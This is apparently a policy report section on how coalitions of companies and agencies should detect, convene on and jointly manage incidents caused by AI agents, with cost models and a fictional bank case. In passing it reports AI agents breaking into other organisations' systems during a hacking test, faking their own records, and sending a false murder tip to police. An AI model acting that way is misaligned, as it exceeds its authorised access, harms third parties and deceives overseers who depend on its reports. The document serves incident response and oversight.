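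Of GovAI's seven proposals, better tracing would do the most to help organisations call others in. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken in but did not know whom to call. The other proposals would mainly help the industry learn after an incident, which is the brief's aim. As GovAI summarises them, none of the seven would require a developer to warn the affected party.

### The federal process since October

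The US government has asked for faster notice than any of these laws requires. In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers report and immediately repair incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the demand relies on political pressure.

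The Force assigned the design of a procedure to Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day term. Counted from that date, the term ends on 12 February 2027.

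Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, wants the procedure to do more than deliver notices. He said on 17 October that it should let companies and agencies identify potential harms and coordinate their responses, MeriTalk reported. He described telling Anthropic, after the false visa applications had ended, to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence, which goes further than receiving a report.

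Progress by early December was modest. At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The milestones that companies agreed with the White House on 3 December did not include an incident-reporting procedure, though one could help with detection. Under this milestone, CNA reported, the companies would announce by 31 December a process for controls that stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.

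It is also unclear who would act on an early warning. CISA runs the government's main partnership for joint cyber defence, but Geller found no sign of it in the Force's plans in early October. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In the meantime, developers can voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA through channels created by the agencies' October guidance, as Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

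### When convening is worth its cost

A coalition therefore needs its own rule for when to meet. The rule has to let members meet on early, uncertain signs, because waiting for proof uses up the time they have to prevent harm.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm reflects a serious incident. Let *L* be the loss that the members could avoid by acting now instead of later, and *C* the cost of convening them. If they convene for every alarm of this kind, they avoid an average loss of *p* × *L* each time and spend *C*. Convening is worthwhile when:

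*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that convening costs $0.5 million and early action would avoid a loss of $50 million. The threshold probability is then 0.5 / 50, or 1%. Of 100 alarms at this threshold, 99 would be false. The coalition would break even, spending $50 million on meetings to avoid one $50 million loss. At a probability of 5%, 19 alarms in 20 are still false, but convening saves an average of $2 million per alarm after its cost.

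Calling in other organisations takes staff time and carries other risks for members. They may interrupt services as a precaution, or reveal a weakness to a regulator, over an alarm that turns out to be false. In November, the White House task force urged liability relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks, according to Geller in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. Such relief could reduce these risks for victims.

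The avoidable loss is often much smaller than the total harm. By 17 July, for example, OpenAI and Hugging Face could no longer prevent the intrusion, but they could still prevent the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the members cannot change the outcome, *L* is zero and a written report is enough.

Nobody will know *p* or *L* precisely during an emergency, but rough estimates are often enough. If the avoidable loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $100 million, the threshold is between 5% and 0.5%. An alarm with a 10% probability justifies a meeting at either end, so members don't need to agree on the size of the loss first.

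A more serious problem is that the organisation deciding whether to call may not bear the full loss. If Alder would pay the full cost of convening but suffer only $5 million of a $50 million loss, its own threshold for calling is 10%, ten times what it should be for the group. Ignoring an alarm with a 5% probability would then be in Alder's financial interest, so the bank, the cloud provider and the coordinator should each be able to activate the coalition without Alder's agreement.

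Internal thresholds don't solve this problem. In a Future of Life Institute survey that appears to date from late 2025, OpenAI reported that its response plans included escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. Yet in June 2026 its on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue. The activity they were judging seemed to stay inside the company, and no outside organisation had a chance to disagree.

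### Alarm fatigue and graded activation

People who have answered dozens of false alarms respond more slowly to the next one. This alarm fatigue weakens the rule that produced the alarms. Suppose members become so slow that they avoid only $25 million of losses per incident instead of $50 million. The threshold for calling a meeting then rises from 1% to 2%, so the coalition should now ignore some alarms that used to justify one. It also loses $25 million more in each real incident.

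Raising the threshold further would reduce the number of meetings, but the coalition would miss more real incidents. A better solution is to sort the alarms first with a cheaper step. Suppose that two or three organisations hold a short call about each alarm, at $20,000 per call. Out of 100 alarms, they identify the one real incident and rule out 90 of the 99 false ones. The calls cost $2 million in total, and the ten full meetings that follow cost $5 million. The coalition therefore spends $7 million to avoid a $50 million loss, instead of the $50 million it would spend on a full meeting for every alarm. Even if the organisations on the call recognised a real incident only four times in five, the coalition would still gain about $33 million on average after costs.

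The first step takes time, however. If an alarm is as likely to be real as false, and the loss would grow by more than about $0.4 million during a one-hour call, an immediate full response is the better choice on these figures. Coalitions can therefore use three levels and start at whichever one the evidence supports.

| Level | When to start it | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
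| Watch | An unexplained signal that seems confined to one organisation | That organisation's duty officer, and the coordinator's | Open a case, preserve logs, set a time to look again |
| Consult | Another organisation may be affected, or may hold the record that would settle the question | The two or three organisations concerned | Compare specific evidence, take precautions that do little harm, move the case up or down |
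| Full response | Harm has spread outside the developer, or nobody can confirm that the agent has stopped | All core members | Contain the incident, limit its harm and begin recovery |

The bank case would start at full response, because payments are leaving the bank and a program may still be running in its cloud account. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have justified at least a watch. The right time for a consultation would have been 17 July, when OpenAI put its question to Hugging Face. After Anthropic found the false murder tip, a consultation would have meant one phone call to the Philadelphia police.

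Each case needs a deadline by which somebody must close it or escalate it. Without one, open cases pile up until duty officers ignore them. If responders had put the June alert on a two-day watch, they would have looked again on 29 June, before the agents overloaded the internal service. They might have reached the same conclusion, but with two more days of evidence.

Consultation outside working hours also requires someone at each organisation to be available. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and 24-hour contacts at government agencies. This is the company's own description, but these arrangements match what the middle level requires. For incidents that cross borders, the same levels would require foreign contacts and perhaps different triggers.

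### Near-misses and the case for narrow triggers

Alarm fatigue can affect authorities as well as coalitions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting rules produce so many reports that officials may miss the serious ones, and that vague rules lead companies to report different things. This is partly why it prefers voluntary channels for near-misses. The concern is reasonable given how small the Commerce Department's testing centre is.

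The argument for requiring near-miss reports is that no single company can see a pattern that runs across all of them. Hoefer said that near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, goes further than the US agencies by counting near-misses as incidents.

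The events of 2026 weaken the argument for relying on voluntary channels alone. The Forum's members already had their sharing agreement, yet GovAI observed that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems agents had entered, and the developers' own announcements. Members may have warned each other privately. Some developers now publish more, but they can change any reporting framework they write themselves. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

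The Forum's objection to hasty deadlines is sound when the first report has to explain the cause. The EU's Code reduces this problem by allowing updates and a later final report, so the first notice doesn't have to explain the cause.

Most of this disagreement disappears if a near-miss report does not activate a response by default. Developers could send near-misses to the coordinator in a monthly batch, in a fixed format. A weakness that is still open and could harm someone else would justify a consultation the same day. Mandatory reports would still take some of developers' staff time, but they would not distract the coordinator from emergencies.

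Near-miss records would also improve the activation rule, because they are the best source for *p*. Suppose developers have recorded 200 alerts about agents reaching the internet unexpectedly, and in six of them the agent went on to enter somebody else's system. The next such alert then has about a 3% chance of leading to a break-in. That is three times the threshold in the example, so the duty officer has good grounds to call another organisation. The records must include the alerts that came to nothing, because a file containing only the six break-ins would suggest that every alert leads to one.

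## Building one shared account of what is happening

When a coalition first meets, each member has seen a different part of the incident. In the fictional bank case, Alder has its agent's transcript, the bank has its payment records, and the cloud provider has found a program that nobody can explain. The members need to combine these into one shared account. Exchanging all the records would not be enough, because people who read the same records can reach different conclusions.

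### Three levels of awareness

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what is about to happen. Researchers usually divide it into three levels, following a definition that Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with complex systems, published in 1995:

1. *Perception* is seeing the relevant facts. The bank sees that no new false payment orders have appeared since 14:05.
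2. *Comprehension* is understanding what the facts mean. Alder stopped its agent at 14:05, so its engineers conclude that the agent alone was creating the orders.
3. *Projection* is anticipating what comes next. The engineers expect no more false orders.

An error at one level often causes errors at the levels above it. The levels are useful for finding where people disagree, even though some researchers object that seeing, understanding and predicting are too intertwined to separate.

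The bank's security team might accept every fact in the example and still reject Alder's conclusion, because an intruder that has left a program behind may be waiting. The two organisations would then disagree at the second level, about why the orders stopped. Members can also agree on what the facts mean and disagree at the third level, about what will happen next. Suppose the bank and the cloud provider both think the program is dormant. The provider expects it to stay dormant and wants to leave it running to study it, while the bank expects it to become active before the evening payment run and wants to isolate it at once.

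Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. If one member lacks a fact, another can supply the record. If members interpret the facts differently, they need a test that would distinguish the two explanations, such as reading the program's code. If they differ only about the future, they may find a precaution that makes sense under both forecasts. For example, the provider could cut the program off from the payment system and continue to study it.

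Members can agree and still be wrong. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) describes five possible results when two people answer the same question about a situation: both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. A shared mistake is the hardest to notice because nobody objects. Saner and colleagues therefore count awareness as shared only when it is accurate.

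The researchers tested their measures on 17 military personnel and contractors who were training to run rescue operations. The trainees worked through five simulated emergencies in three days, and the researchers compared their answers with what was actually happening in the exercise. Scores that ignored false beliefs made the trainees look better informed than they were. People closely connected to the central coordinating team shared less of the picture, although the researchers had expected them to share more. A single exercise with 17 people is weak evidence, but it gives a coordinator some reason to check that members understand each other, even those at the centre.

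A coordinator can borrow the method by asking two or three members, before each update, to write down separately what they think is happening and what they expect in the next two hours. Comparing the answers will expose differences that people might not mention on a call. Unlike the instructor in an exercise, nobody in a real incident knows the truth, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

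Members do not all need the same information, so Alder sent different messages to the bank and to Birch. The shared account should contain only the facts that affect more than one member's work, which also keeps it short enough to read in an emergency.

### How to keep the record

A coalition can maintain its shared picture with six rules:

1. Put every event on one timeline in one time zone, normally Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).
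2. Give each entry a source and a level of confidence.
3. List the unknowns separately, with a person responsible for each and a time by which they will report back.
4. Name one keeper and a deputy, and let nobody else change the record.
5. Send updates at fixed times, even when nothing has changed.
6. Leave corrected entries visible, with the time of the correction and the reason for it.

The keeper should convert every time to UTC and flag any clock that nobody has checked. If the bank's server runs on local time, one hour ahead of UTC, the same intrusion will appear at 12:50 in its log and at 11:50 in Alder's transcript. Members could mistake it for two intrusions and start searching for a second agent. It also helps to note when the coalition learned of each event, because this later explains why members acted as they did.

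Words such as "probably" mean different things to different people, so the members should agree on what each level of confidence requires. In the example below, *high* means two independent records agree. *Medium* means one first-hand record, or an interpretation that fits all the known facts. *Low* means a second-hand report or a guess. Interpretations get their own entries so that the keeper can withdraw one without changing the facts it is based on.

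The keeper should work for the coordinator, since Alder has an interest in how serious the incident looks. When members disagree, the keeper writes down both explanations and the evidence that would decide between them, but does not settle the argument. Each entry keeps the TLP label of the message it came from.

Fixed update times protect the people doing the work from interruptions. A bank executive who knows the next update will come at 17:30 has less reason to interrupt an engineer at 17:00. Urgent news should still go out immediately.

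### The bank case at hour 2 and hour 8

Suppose the coordinator activates the coalition at 14:30 UTC, after the bank has verified Alder's message. Two hours later, the record might look like this:

**Case 0417, hour 2 (16:30 UTC). Keeper: coordinator's duty officer. Next update: 17:30.**

| No. | Time (UTC) | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:50 | Alder's agent entered the payment system | Alder's transcript; bank's login records | High |
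| 2 | 11:55–13:30 | The agent created 40 payment orders, and 12 payments went out | Alder's transcript; bank's payment records | High |
| 3 | 14:05 | Alder stopped the agent | Alder's engineers | Medium |
| 4 | 14:05–16:30 | No new false orders appeared | Bank's payment records | Medium |
| 5 | 15:40 | The cloud provider found the agent's program in the bank's account, apparently inactive | Cloud provider | Medium |
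| 6 | n/a | Interpretation: the false payments have ended | Alder, from entries 3 to 5 | Medium |

*Unknown:* What does the program do? (Cloud provider, by 19:30.) Has the agent entered other banks? (Banks' sharing centre, by 22:00.)

*Under way:* The bank is checking large payments by hand until 20:00. The receiving banks are tracing the 12 payments.

By hour 8, one of these entries has turned out to be wrong. The keeper leaves entries 1 to 5 as they were and makes these changes:

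**Case 0417, hour 8 (22:30 UTC). Next update: 23:30.**

| No. | Time (UTC) | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | n/a | WITHDRAWN at 19:05 because of entry 7. Previously: "The false payments have ended" | Keeper | n/a |
| 7 | 18:45 | The program created three new payment orders, and the bank held them | Bank's payment records; cloud provider's logs | High |
| 8 | 19:10 | The cloud provider isolated the program | Cloud provider | Medium |
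| 9 | n/a | Interpretation: the program ran on a timer and did not need the agent | Cloud provider, from the program's code | Medium |

*Unknown:* Did the program copy itself to another account? (Cloud provider, by 00:30.) Has the agent entered other banks? (28 of 30 have found nothing, and two have not replied.)

*Under way:* The bank will continue its checks until the coalition agrees to end them.

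Entry 4 was true at hour 2 and is still true. Alder's mistake was attributing the quiet period to the agent's shutdown. The bank had planned to stop its checks at 20:00 because of entry 6, so the keeper had to tell the bank about the correction at 19:05 without waiting for the next update. This is easier if the record shows which decisions depend on which entries. If the keeper had silently deleted entry 6, anyone with the earlier version might have kept relying on it.

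### Three reports from one source

Coalitions can also become too confident by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose another developer, Cedar, uses the same test software as Alder, so the members wonder whether Cedar has also lost control of an agent. They initially put the probability at 10%. Three members then report that Cedar is affected. Each report is four times as likely if Cedar is affected as if it is not.

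The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

odds after *n* independent reports = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

After one report, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. After three, they are 64 to 9, or about 88%.

| Reports received | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if all repeat the first |
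|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |

Now suppose the cloud provider noticed odd traffic from Cedar's account and mentioned it to a security agency. The agency put it in a bulletin, and the banks' sharing centre passed the bulletin on. The coalition now has reports from three organisations, all based on one observation. The second and third reports would have arrived whether or not Cedar was affected, so they add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 31%.

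That is more than enough to justify calling Cedar, which can check its own systems. It is a poor basis for telling Cedar's customers to disconnect, though that might be reasonable at 88%. If the cloud provider later finds a harmless explanation for the traffic, all three reports lose their value. A coalition that had counted them separately might withdraw one and keep believing the other two.

Many real reports fall between these extremes. If the agency examined the cloud provider's logs itself before issuing the bulletin, its report adds something, though less than a fresh observation would. If that check multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, the probability rises from 31% to 40%. The keeper does not need to calculate this during an emergency. Asking each member "How do you know?" and writing the original observation in the source column will prevent most of the error. Identical wording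 or the same unusual figure in two reports suggests that they share a source. News stories need the same treatment, because an unnamed official quoted in one may be a member of the coalition.

AI agents made a similar error in July 2026, during the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents repeated to each other that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task legitimately. The claim was false. The agents had inferred it from a document and none had observed such a check, so their confirmations added no evidence. Some agents had begun to sign their messages cryptographically, which showed who had sent a claim but not whether it was true. The same limit applies to signed messages that a coalition exchanges over a secure channel. Simon, who works on security at Microsoft,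 relied on published accounts and did not have the full transcripts.

### Why AI incidents are hard to reconstruct

Good records cannot make up for evidence that nobody collected. Evidence was a main concern at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, which had more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups. NIST's report on the workshop, published on 2 November, collects participants' views and does not measure how often each problem occurs, but the problems are easy to recognise in the incidents of 2026.

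Some of the records needed to explain an AI incident are never made. Security teams usually monitor networks, machines and logins. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that such monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. For instance, the bank's login record shows that somebody used a valid password, but not what led the agent to try it. Participants wanted organisations to record an agent's reasoning and execution as well.

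Those records need an outside check, because agents can fake them, as OpenAI's did in July. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advised companies to keep logs where agents cannot reach them and to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim. Entry 1 in the specimen has high confidence because the bank's login records support Alder's transcript, and the agent wrote only the transcript. Two experts who had studied the transcript would not have provided the same assurance, because a faked line would have misled both.

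Other records exist but are deleted too soon. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May, according to TechRadar. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have none from the incident left to compare by then. Keeping everything is also risky, because prompts, outputs and records of tool use may contain sensitive information. MeriTalk reported that workshop participants saw a tension between preserving these records for investigators and protecting the information in them. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the full records, set a normal deletion date, and suspend deletion as soon as somebody opens a case.

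Investigators also cannot rely on running the agent again. Engineers can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the steps that caused it, but an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, partly because many models generate text partly at random. Suppose the agent breaks into the bank in 5% of runs. If Alder repeats the test 20 times on an isolated copy, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it sees no break-in, so a clean set of reruns does not clear the agent. If a rerun does produce a break-in, that shows the agent is capable of one, but investigators still need records from the day to establish what it did.

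Even complete records may be scattered across several vendors. A bank that bought its AI system through a reseller may have no contract with the developer and no right to see the developer's logs. ExecutiveGov reported that participants called for contracts that settle this in advance, with terms on incident notices, audits and the supply of evidence. They also wanted common formats for documenting incidents. Organisations that train or test agents also need evidence from those affected, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to set up a channel through which affected third parties can send reports and information.

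Access to a developer's offices does not guarantee a complete record either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for two days in early August. When they noted gaps in the data in their second report, OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR credited OpenAI's openness with greatly improving the result. A coalition will rarely have two weeks to discover that its evidence is incomplete, so an entry such as "no sign of other victims" should specify which records were searched and for which dates.

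MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to examine whether its guidance on managing logs should cover AI models and forensic evidence. Until a common format exists, coalition members will have to agree on one themselves.

### Rumours that nobody corrects

People outside the coalition also try to understand what is happening, often with less information. Before he wrote about AI agents, Simon studied how people communicate in emergencies, including the 2014 kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers. A military gag order left the public without official information, so people turned to WhatsApp, where unverified claims spread faster than anyone could check them. Simon found that officials corrected none of the rumours during the operation. One rumour gained credibility because it was worded like a statement from the military spokesperson.

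Crowds can sometimes correct themselves. Simon cites a study of Twitter after an earthquake, in which users mostly affirmed true reports and more often questioned or denied false ones. He suggests that the difference depends on whether people can check a claim and have a reason to. This is a hypothesis, since the cases involved different events and platforms. It does not show that an official denial would have stopped the rumours in 2014.

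An AI incident may be more like the kidnapping than the earthquake. The bank's customers can see their own balances, but they cannot see whether an agent is still inside the payment system. If they hear that it is emptying accounts, they may rush to withdraw their money. The bank therefore has good reason to publish a short statement early, while much is still uncertain. The statement should follow the same rules as a first message between members, and also tell customers what to do. At hour 2, the bank could truthfully have said that it had seen no new false payments since 14:05. If it had announced that the incident was over, it would have had to retract the announcement less than three hours later.

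The bank should publish every statement in one place that customers already know, so that they can check whether a forwarded message really came from the bank. It should also correct specific rumours that could lead people to harm themselves or others. But denials can give away secrets, because if officials deny every false rumour and stay silent about the true ones, people will soon learn to read silence as confirmation. The coalition can reduce this risk by naming in advance the subjects it will not discuss, such as an unrepaired flaw, and then declining to comment on any rumour about them, true or false.

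## Who decides, and how many to consult first

Members who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do. In the fictional bank case, the cloud provider found the agent's program in the bank's account at 15:40 but did not isolate it until 19:10. In those three and a half hours, the program created three more payment orders. The provider wanted to study the program while it ran, the bank wanted it cut off, and nobody had agreed beforehand who would decide.

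### Four ways to decide

The choice was difficult because isolating the program could also interrupt payment services running in the same account. The table shows how the members might have decided under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens to the program | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member decides alone | The provider leaves it running, or isolates it and stops card payments without warning | Nobody has to wait | Members' actions can conflict |
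| A lead organisation decides | The lead hears both sides and chooses | One decision, quickly | The lead may lack a vital fact or have an interest in the outcome |
| A joint command agrees on common objectives | Members rank stopping false payments above studying the program, so the provider isolates it | Members follow one plan but control their own systems | Agreeing takes time, and responsibility can blur |
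| All must consent | It runs until the provider changes its mind | No member has to accept an action it opposes | One refusal or one unanswered phone blocks everything |

Deciding alone is right when an action affects nobody else. Birch can cancel its own leaked key without a meeting. A lead organisation works well when one member has both the evidence and the power to act, but that is rare in AI incidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that no single actor has authority or control across developers, cloud providers, infrastructure and government. In the bank case, Alder knows most about the agent but has the most to gain from calling the incident minor.

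Requiring everyone's consent favours inaction, which can also cause harm, so the rule is less fair than it looks. The bank bore the risk while the provider withheld its consent. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as the group grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a sensible proposal, the chance that all agree is 77% with five members, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty.

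### How unified command works

US emergency services have long used the third arrangement. It grew out of a Californian firefighting system of the 1970s, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*. The Incident Command System, the standard US way to organise an emergency response, normally puts one commander in charge. When no single organisation has the authority or resources to manage an incident, several can form a unified command instead.

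FEMA's *Unified Command* describes an arrangement in which representatives of the responsible organisations agree on objectives and priorities and write one action plan, without a single "Commander". Each organisation then directs its own people and equipment to carry out its part. FEMA's *Unified Command (Continued)* specifies that each employee still reports to only one supervisor.

A training text, *Command and Management Under NIMS—Part 2*, gives the example of a chemical spill that contaminates a reservoir. The fire department, the water authority and the local environmental authority might share command. The fire crew might want to hose the chemical off the road, while the water authority would object that the chemical would drain into the reservoir. If the agencies have already agreed that keeping the chemical out of the water comes first, the crew will look for another way to clear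 the road.

The members of the bank coalition could have done the same at their first meeting by agreeing on three objectives, in this order:

1. Stop any more false payments from leaving the bank.
2. Recover the 12 that have gone out.
3. Preserve the evidence.

This order would have settled the argument at 15:40. The bank would have told the provider which payment services shared the account, and the provider would have saved a copy of the program and isolated it, without either instructing the other.

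Unified command depends on members doing what they agreed to do. Fire and water authorities have a public duty to help and little to gain by delaying. Alder competes with Birch and may expect a lawsuit from the bank, so it has reasons to delay. Public agencies have used unified command for decades, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence that it would work for a coalition of companies whose interests conflict.

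### The government's version for cyber incidents

The US government adapted the idea for computer security in *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive known as PPD-41. The directive introduced the Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary group that agencies form to handle a single significant cyber incident. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health.

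Senior National Security Council committees and the Cyber Response Group, a standing interagency body, can order agencies to form a Unified Coordination Group (UCG). Agencies must also form one if at least two of them request it, or if a significant incident affects infrastructure whose disruption could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The department responsible for the affected industry also joins, such as the Treasury for banks. Companies, states and foreign counterparts may take part if the incident requires it.

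The directive's stated aim is "unity of effort", and it leaves each agency's legal powers unchanged. Neither a unified command nor a UCG can order Alder to stop its agent, the provider to isolate a machine or the bank to hold a payment. Some members may have such powers independently of the group. For example, a regulator may be able to instruct the bank, and investigators may be able to get a court order.

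The directive also leaves companies some decisions that a coalition might expect the government to make. The government usually lets an affected company manage the effects on its own business and customers, and federal responders generally defer to it on notifying other companies. If the bank is too embarrassed to warn other companies, the agencies may hesitate to do it instead. A coalition can avoid this by getting each member's permission in advance to send warnings that don't name it.

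An incident caused by an AI agent fits the directive only in part. The directive's definition of a cyber incident does not require a human attacker, so the break-in at the bank would qualify, though 40 false payments at one bank would probably not count as significant. Anthropic's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, because it endangered no computer system or data. The FBI's role could also cause friction, because Alder's engineers might have to explain their mistakes to a group that includes the people investigating their company.

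### A national plan that is still a draft

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan explains how these federal groups should work with everyone else. The government issued it in 2016 and appears never to have replaced it. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft that was open for public comment until 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Oikonomikos Tachydromos's *Πώς θα αντιδράσουν σε κυβερνοεπίθεση επιπέδου «Black»*, a Greek news report that drew on Newsweek, still described the update as a draft on 28 November 2026.

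The draft plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. It applies from level 2 on a severity scale of 0 to 5, and agencies may form a UCG from level 3. The 2016 directive presented the UCG partly as a way to bring in private companies, but the draft describes a federal body that may include outsiders "in limited circumstances". CISA would instead work with companies mainly through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Members of an AI coalition should therefore plan on a liaison with the UCG rather than a seat in it.

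The draft also covers only the cyber part of an incident. If a false schedule stops treatment chemicals from reaching a water company, other emergency arrangements deal with the water supply. PPD-41 allows for a combined group in such cases, which would at least put those restoring the schedule in contact with the people protecting the water supply.

The agencies named in these plans are also changing. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 a White House official described a reorganisation of cyber coordination through the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The official said CISA planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff, with at least 400 more expected. Townhall is a partisan outlet and the hiring is only planned, but it would reverse some of the agency's losses. Reports differ on who is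 acting as national cyber director. Matishak named Kirsten Davies, while Townhall reported that Jay Clayton was filling in and that Davies was awaiting Senate confirmation.

CISA's priorities may matter more than its staff numbers. On 26 October it published a strategy that focuses on removing adversaries from critical infrastructure and gives less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. An AI agent that breaks into a company without being told to is a hazard, but there is no adversary behind it. Unless the agent reaches critical infrastructure, CISA may give the incident little attention, leaving the coalition to make its own decisions.

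### What consultation costs

Asking more people before a decision makes a mistake less likely, but harm continues while they answer. A simple model, using only invented numbers, compares the two effects.

Members reply independently, and their reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours. A member who has not yet answered is therefore equally likely to answer in the next minute, however long the coordinator has already waited. Each reply has an independent 20% chance of supplying the fact that prevents a wrong decision. Without this fact, the coalition makes a mistake that costs $10 million. The coordinator reads the replies together when the waiting ends.

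With *n* members, the first reply arrives after 2/*n* hours on average, because any of them might be the first. The next takes another 2/(*n* − 1) hours, and so on until the last member, who takes another 2 hours. The average wait for everyone is therefore:

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*) hours

The chance that nobody supplies the fact is 0.8ⁿ. If each hour of delay costs *D* million dollars, the expected cost in millions is:

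*D* × (average wait) + 10 × 0.8ⁿ

With five members, the average wait is about 4.6 hours and the chance of a mistake is 33%. At $1 million an hour, the delay costs $4.6 million and the risk of a mistake adds $3.3 million. The total, calculated from unrounded figures, is about $7.8 million.

| Members who must reply | Average wait (hours) | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost at $1 million an hour | Expected cost at $5 million an hour |
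|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 2.0 | 80% | $10.0 million | $18.0 million |
| 5 | 4.6 | 33% | $7.8 million | $26.1 million |
| 10 | 5.9 | 11% | $6.9 million | $30.4 million |
| 20 | 7.2 | 1% | $7.3 million | $36.1 million |

When delay is fairly cheap, it is worth waiting for about 10 to 14 members. Beyond that, each extra member prevents few mistakes but still lengthens the wait. When delay costs $5 million an hour, deciding at once is better than waiting for one member, which is better than waiting for five.

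The coalition can do better by asking many members and waiting for only some of them to reply. If it asks ten and decides after the first five replies, the average wait falls from 4.6 hours to 1.3, because the coordinator no longer depends on any particular five. At $5 million an hour, this costs about $9.7 million, slightly less than deciding at once. Deciding after three replies lowers the cost to $8.5 million. If the coalition asks twenty members and decides after the first five replies, the cost is $6.1 million.

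Every extra member asked can leak the details of an unrepaired flaw, and someone has to read the replies. But the model uses separate numbers for how many members to ask and how many answers to wait for, which coalitions often treat as the same number.

### When the slowest member knows the most

The weakest assumption in the model is that a fast reply is as likely as a slow one to contain the decisive fact. A large developer with staff on duty all night may answer in minutes but know little about the damage. A foreign regulator's staff may be asleep or need a translation. The victim may be the only one who knows that the machine the others want to shut down also runs a hospital's payroll, but may be too busy restoring its systems to answer.

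In the extreme case, one of the ten members always has the fact and always replies last, while the other nine never have it. The table compares this case with the original model, assuming delay costs $1 million an hour.

| Rule | Expected cost if any reply may hold the fact | Expected cost if only the last reply holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Decide on the first five of ten replies | $4.6 million | $11.3 million |
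| Wait for all ten | $6.9 million | $5.9 million |

The rule that was best is now the worst, because it delays the coalition by more than an hour, produces five replies that cannot help, and does not prevent the mistake. Five quick answers may also make the members overconfident.

If delay costs $5 million an hour, waiting for the last member costs $29.3 million, far more than the mistake it prevents. The coordinator should try to get that member's answer sooner. If a direct phone call gets the answer in half an hour on average, the delay costs $2.5 million and the coalition avoids the mistake.

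Requiring a fixed number of replies is therefore a poor rule by itself. For each action they might take, members should name the one or two organisations whose answer could show that the action is wrong. The coordinator calls those organisations first and waits for their answers until a set deadline, while others may reply if they have something to add. For isolating the program in the bank's account, the organisation to call is the bank, because it knows which services would stop. In Philadelphia it was the police department, because only the department could check whether detectives had followed the false tip.

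### Consulting without giving a veto

Members can consult each other without needing everyone's permission if they agree on a few rules. The coordinator sends everyone the proposed action, the reason for it and a deadline for objections. If an essential organisation doesn't reply, somebody must try to reach it by phone. Silence from any other member counts as no objection. Anyone who objects must name a harm or a missing fact. The person deciding must answer the objection in the shared record but does not have to accept it.

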